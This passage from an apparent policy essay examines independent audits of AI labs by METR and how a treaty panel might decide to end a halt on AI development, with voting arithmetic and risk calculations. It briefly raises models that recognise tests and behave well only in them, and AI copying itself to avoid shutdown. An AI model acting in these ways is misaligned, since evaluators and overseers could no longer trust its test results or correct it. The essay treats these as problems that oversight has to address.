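Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks METR's team is far too small. In comments in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they will spend most of their time keeping up with paperwork. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to that of the government examiners who work permanently inside large American banks. Krell points out that those examiners work in teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

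Six people are enough to review a Risk Report every three to six months, but not to watch everything that happens at a company where thousands of AI agents may be working at once. Barrett and colleagues needed about four months of one person's work to review a single published safety case. Six people working full time could do that in about three weeks. METR also spent about three weeks on the Opus 4.6 report.

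Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site, over three visits, investigating OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. These details come from *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. Reviewers will probably have to rely on such tools more and more, and they will then need a way to check the tools, which may come from the company under review.

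METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and investigates incidents at both. A systematic mistake by METR, such as trusting one kind of test too much, would affect what the public believes about two of the leading developers at once. More review organisations would help, but training competent reviewers takes time, and AI companies can usually pay them more than review organisations can.

### Depending on the company

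METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It does accept access to models and free use of them, which it also needs for its other research. A company that disliked METR's findings could therefore make that research much harder by withdrawing access, even though it has no payments to withhold.

So far METR has not behaved like a reviewer that fears this. It reported that Anthropic had miscounted a survey, and it found the company's argument inadequate. But in every review described here, it agreed that the immediate danger was low, which a timid reviewer would have said even if the models weren't safe. Giving reviewers some models with planted dangers, an idea from the discussion of Gujarat, would help show whether they report the dangers they find. The most important test of a reviewer's honesty will be a case where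 an honest answer would make the company lose a product.

Access also depends on what employees feel able to say. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is correct, the dismissals are likely to make remaining employees more careful around outside evaluators, who will not know what those employees leave out.

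Companies have secrets worth protecting, and confidentiality has worked reasonably well so far. Anthropic removed five passages from the public report on Opus 4.6, four as intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read all five and thought Anthropic could have published part of one, but said the passages had little influence on its conclusions, so readers who trust METR lose very little by not seeing them.

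A rival government may not trust an American testing organisation such as METR. Dong wrote that Beijing already sees these organisations as tied to American companies. A Chinese reviewer with the same access as an Anthropic employee would solve that problem, but would also learn how to build Anthropic's models. Each country could instead appoint its own reviewers at home and allow the other side to question them, set some of the tests, and see what they had removed and why. This would show each government how the other interprets its own evidence, but wouldn't show that the evidence was complete.

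### What people hear

In May 2026, METR concluded that the risk was very low but that Anthropic had not shown this. A busy minister or investor is likely to remember the first conclusion. A developer can quote it accurately, and the public may then feel more confident than the reviewers do. Reviewers could make this less likely by publishing the assurance level with every verdict or by stating the two conclusions as separate findings. METR already rates the evidence, the reasoning and its agreement with each claim separately. It also recommends that people read its review of Anthropic's first draft to see what the company had to fix.

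The risk of false comfort grows when approval has legal consequences. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models. A developer sued by someone harmed by its model could then have used the certificate as a defence. Certifiers would compete for customers who mainly wanted protection from lawsuits, much as Gujarat's auditors competed for plants that wanted a passing result. Another 2025 California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. That might deter auditors from inventing results, but it would do little about an auditor who sincerely overrates a paying customer's argument.

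## Deciding when a halt on AI development may end

An auditor who puts too much trust in one developer's safety argument may let one dangerous model through. If a treaty halts advanced AI development everywhere, the people deciding when to lift the halt could make the same mistake for every developer at once.

Starting a halt is comparatively simple because a limit on training compute needs little interpretation. The parties would have to judge whether alignment research had succeeded before ending one, and the results of that research are often ambiguous.

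Suppose that during a halt researchers find a training method that cuts a model's lies from 20 percent of test conversations to 1 percent. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. METR raised the same doubt about Claude Opus 4.6. Even if the improvement is real, it has been shown only in a model small enough to be permitted during the halt. The parties want to know whether the method would work on much more capable models, but nobody can check without building one.

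Developers would also lose their easiest argument, that a model is too weak to do severe harm by scheming. Google DeepMind could argue this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a developer that wants to build far stronger models can't rely on it for long. It would have to show that those models have acceptable aims, which DeepMind did not attempt to show for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

AI systems may do much of the research. Carlsmith sees this as the main use for the time a halt provides, because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident that such systems were either aligned or under control. Reviewers might have to judge evidence produced by systems whose honesty was in question.

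The parties' interests make it harder to decide when a halt may end. In a dispute over cheating, a suspicious rival challenges one party's hopeful reading of the evidence. But after several years of a halt, both governments may have idle data centres and impatient companies, and neither would have much reason to look for faults in a result that would let them both resume development.

### Who would decide, and by what standard?

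*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should stop work on similar models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews such proposals and sets out a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would allow developers to train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. The MIRI draft treaty would halt large training runs altogether. Carlsmith favours "greenlighting", in which developers must meet a standard before each new level of ability and no single decision ends the restraint for good.

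| Proposal | Who judges | Standard for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett | Each developer, all developers jointly, a shared auditor or a regulator | A safety threshold, probably stricter than the danger threshold that triggered the pause |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A network of government AI safety institutes | The risk is not "unacceptable" |
| Scher and colleagues | Left open | Possibly years of success in alignment research and an established consensus |
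| Carlsmith | A neutral regulator within a country; no settled answer between rivals | A good enough safety case for the next stage, weighed against the cost of delay |

Letting each developer decide for itself when to resume is the riskiest arrangement. If several people can each take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them will take it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five developers have paused, the danger remains, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it has passed. If their errors are independent, there is a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one resumes.

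A joint vote would avoid this, but it might break competition law, and every voter would be losing money during the pause. Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor, whose permission all the developers would need, is more promising. They suggest that a model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed, so that a lucky result would be less likely to end the pause. They leave the threshold to later research and expect whoever applies it to need discretion. They also warn that a developer that is behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. It would have the same reason to prolong one, so self-interest could bias judgments either for or against ending the pause.

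Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, AI safety institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. The institutes are independent of the developers but belong to governments, which would be the parties to the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues list seven institutes, none of them in China. They also report that rewording a test can greatly change a model's score, and that Britain's institute says evaluations can't certify a system as safe. An institute that ended a pause because of good test results would be claiming more about the system's safety than its own evaluators do.

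Scher and colleagues say only that the conditions for lifting their halt might include successful alignment research, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. In an online version of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, Article XIII has the treaty agency's own officials test models and choose the methods. Governments may receive a summary of the results but not access to one another's models. The tests help the agency decide whether to revise the treaty's limits, but the article contains no rule for ending the halt. If the Executive Council had to decide on ending it by consensus, as it does on breaches, either the United States or China could keep the halt in force.

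Carlsmith's staged approval would work best within one country. An AI regulator could judge safety cases without controlling a model, just as an aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any. He sees no comparable neutral body between rival countries. A safety case may reveal a developer's most valuable methods, and the United States would assume that anything an international reviewer saw would reach China. Leaked methods would also help hidden projects, which would shorten how long a halt could last. The leading country could share its methods openly, but it would give up its lead. Carlsmith hopes that AI tools or more neutral reviewers might help get around the problem, but he doesn't claim to have a solution.

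### Near-proof, or the cost of another year

Some supporters of a halt would lift it only after a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus. They have good reason to be strict, since nobody could undo a mistake that killed everyone. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators demand precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than the 10 percent chance of extinction that many experts attribute to AI. They would prepare for a long halt and let leaders shorten it later, because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

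Carlsmith objects that such a standard does not account for what happens in the meantime. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation before a safe superintelligence could help prevent either, and people would keep dying of diseases it might cure.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes this argument much further. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and he considers only the interests of people already alive. Suppose someone has 40 years left but would live another 1,400 with a safe superintelligence. Even with a 97 percent chance that it kills them at once, their expected remaining life is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than they have now. They might still do better to wait if the risk is falling, so whether to wait depends mainly on how fast it falls.

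A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if development resumes now, and d the amount by which another year of research would reduce it. Let b be the chance of dying from something else during that year. Suppose a safe superintelligence would remove that other danger completely. The chances of reaching a good outcome are then:

- resume now: 1 − r
- wait a year: (1 − b)(1 − r + d)

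Waiting is better when

d > b(1 − r) / (1 − b).

Carlsmith puts b at about 0.75 percent a year for an average person and 0.1 percent for civilisation as a whole. He reports that Bostrom uses 2.5 percent for an individual, which he considers too high. Each rate implies a different minimum fall in the risk:

| Yearly chance of another disaster (b) | Fall needed if the risk is 20 percent | Fall needed if the risk is 2 percent |
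|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent (civilisation) | 0.08 points | 0.10 points |
| 0.75 percent (individual, Carlsmith) | 0.60 points | 0.74 points |
| 2.5 percent (individual, Bostrom) | 2.05 points | 2.51 points |

In the bottom right-hand cell, the required fall in risk is larger than the total risk, so waiting can't be worthwhile. More generally, once the remaining risk is no greater than b, another year of waiting isn't worthwhile even if research would eliminate it. For civilisation, at Carlsmith's rate, that threshold is a risk of one in 1,000. This standard is strict but well short of proof.

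Carlsmith thinks the early years of a halt would easily reduce the risk by more than enough to justify the delay, so he would accept a halt of at least a few years and perhaps much longer. In Bostrom's models, the best strategy is often to move quickly to the brink of superintelligence and then pause briefly before full deployment.

The two differ largely over whose interests count. Carlsmith calls it "a morally glaring omission" to ignore future people when the whole future is at risk. Bostrom stresses in a preface to the online edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the paper leaves out other important factors. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

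Weighing the cost of delay seems more reasonable in principle than demanding proof, but it gives a party that wants to resume more ways to justify doing so. If the true risk is 20 percent and falling by 1 point a year, and b is 0.75 percent, then waiting is right. But one party might read the evidence hopefully and conclude that the risk is already below 0.75 percent. Another might accept the 20 percent figure but conclude that alignment research has stalled and will lower the risk by only 0.3 points next year. Both would vote to resume, despite reaching opposite conclusions about the research. A standard close to proof would prevent either party from resuming on these grounds.

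Secret projects limit how long a halt can last, because better training methods keep reducing the compute they need. Carlsmith calculates that if methods improved at the recent pace during a halt, a secret project with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could match them in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects this improvement to slow during a halt, though AI that automates research could speed it up.

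He would therefore let the standard change if unapproved projects were catching up. This is sensible, because a halt is of little use if it leaves the least careful developer in the lead. But like the escape clause in Anthropic's old policy, this exception could let a party justify resuming by taking an alarming view of what its rivals were doing.

### Would a joint panel agree?

The parties might hope that experts from both sides would reach the same conclusion if they examined the evidence together long enough. Scientists have a method for this called adversarial collaboration. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes it as a process in which opponents jointly design decisive tests.

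The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes a project that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in the spring of 2023. The worried participants were all specialists in relevant fields. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, and two were specialists. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

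Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25 percent | 20 percent |
| Sceptical | 0.10 percent | 0.12 percent |

The worried group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Many participants said the discussions had not caused even these small changes. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

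The groups started from different assumptions. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The worried group thought of large mammals and other species that died out after more intelligent humans arrived. According to *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if perfectly rational people begin with the same prior beliefs, they can't go on disagreeing once they know one another's estimates. These participants clearly began with different prior beliefs, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

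If panel members applied such figures to a decision to resume, they could agree on the standard and still vote differently. With b at 0.1 percent, a member who put the risk at 20 percent would wait as long as research was reducing it by more than 0.08 percentage points a year, while a member who put it at 0.12 percent would wait only if the next year's research removed at least five sixths of it.

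The participants also looked for questions, mostly answerable by 2030, that would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would shift the views of the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, and its absence would reassure the others. But the institute expected one of its best questions to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair by only about 1.2 points.

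This study is only a rough guide to how a panel would behave. Its organisers chose people because they disagreed and asked them about the rest of the century, whereas a panel would answer narrower questions about particular results. The estimates also predate the AI-driven hacking incidents of 2026, which may have shifted some of the sceptics' views. A 2025 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, listed in Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, reports the findings, but nobody seems to have published a repeat with the same people.

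Evidence from other sciences is a little more encouraging. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scientists who had worked with their opponents. About 34 percent said somebody's beliefs had changed, 24 percent said nobody's had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. A panel on AI could be similarly useful if it found, for example, that a training method worked on models that write out their reasoning and failed on those that don't.

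### Five reviewers, or one reviewer five times

Since a panel may not agree, the parties will probably need a vote. For example, if each of five reviewers is right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. If they all err together, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time. Expanding the panel to 15 would raise the majority's accuracy to about 95 percent if errors were independent, but would not improve it if the reviewers always erred together.

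Reviewers from different employers can easily make the same mistake. An American institute, a Chinese institute, a university, an insurer and a nonprofit might all rely on the same test conversations. If the model behaves well because it recognises the tests, all five will be wrong, even if they are honest and well paid. It would be better for one to examine the model's inner workings, another to examine its training records, and a third to check whether the testing method exposes dangers that engineers have deliberately planted in other models. They should also collect some of their own data, because a fault in the developer's records would mislead everyone who used them.

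The panel can put the burden of proof on the party that wants to resume by requiring four votes out of five. With the same reviewers, the results are:

| Rule and type of error | Dangerous plan approved | Safe plan approved |
|---|---|---|
| Three votes, independent errors | 16 percent | 84 percent |
| Four votes, independent errors | 3 percent | 53 percent |
| Either rule, shared errors | 30 percent | 70 percent |

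The stricter rule prevents most dangerous approvals, but it also blocks nearly half of the safe ones, which prolongs the halt when it could safely end. If the reviewers always make the same mistakes, the stricter rule makes no difference, because every vote is unanimous.

### A possible procedure

The parties could combine these elements roughly as follows.

1. Before the research results arrive, they publish the criteria for the next stage, including which tests count and what happens if somebody has to restart one. As with the whaling formula, missing or weak data should count against going ahead.

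2. Two teams receive the same models, data and computing power. One makes the case for resuming and the other the case against, and each completes a first report before seeing the other's.

3. A panel that belongs to neither team decides. Its members use different methods, and each records an opinion before they discuss the case. In the forecasting study, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds, so members who deliberate together from the start may simply follow one another.

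4. The panel publishes its vote, and dissenters publish their reasons. If secrecy prevents them from giving some of the evidence, they say what kind of evidence is missing.

5. Resuming takes four votes out of five, and approval covers one stage only, such as a tripling of the compute ceiling. The panel votes on fixed dates, so nobody can call a vote right after a lucky result.

The panel should also avoid reducing its uncertainty to one number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. One side is known to have a star, and three others might have one. The evidence supports a one-in-six chance of rolling a star, but the true chance could be as high as four in six. A panel could report a lower and an upper figure in the same way for the claim that resuming is safe. A party that bears the burden of proof would have to rely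 on the lower one.

Developers will train their models to meet published criteria, and a model can pass a known test without becoming safer. The panel could keep the test questions secret, but then the parties would have to trust whoever wrote them. American and Chinese negotiators could also agree on a test that neither side's researchers consider important. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness, warns that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may likewise concern something peripheral to them all. Trying out the tests together before the treaty, as seismologists did with their monitoring network, would expose some of these problems, but nobody could try them on models that don't exist yet.

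The procedure can't force a government to accept the result, and a party that lost the vote could still withdraw from the treaty. It might sincerely believe that the panel was too cautious, and it might be right, because panel members would expect far more blame for approving development that led to a disaster than for prolonging a halt.

The choice of panel members could undo most of the other safeguards. Suppose two of the five members always vote to resume, and the other three are independent and right 70 percent of the time. The chance of approving a dangerous plan rises from 16 to 66 percent under the three-vote rule, and from 3 to 22 percent under the four-vote rule. If two members always vote against resuming, a safe plan can never get four votes. A government can bias the panel in these ways without appointing anyone dishonest, by choosing experts whose published views it likes.

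Drawing members by lot, as Gujarat did with its auditors, would stop the parties from picking individuals but not from shaping the list of candidates. Many people who know enough about alignment research to serve have worked for an AI company or for a group that campaigns for a halt. The parties could set quotas for each background and let each side strike a few names. They would need to agree on these rules before the halt begins, while neither side knows which experts will later favour resuming.
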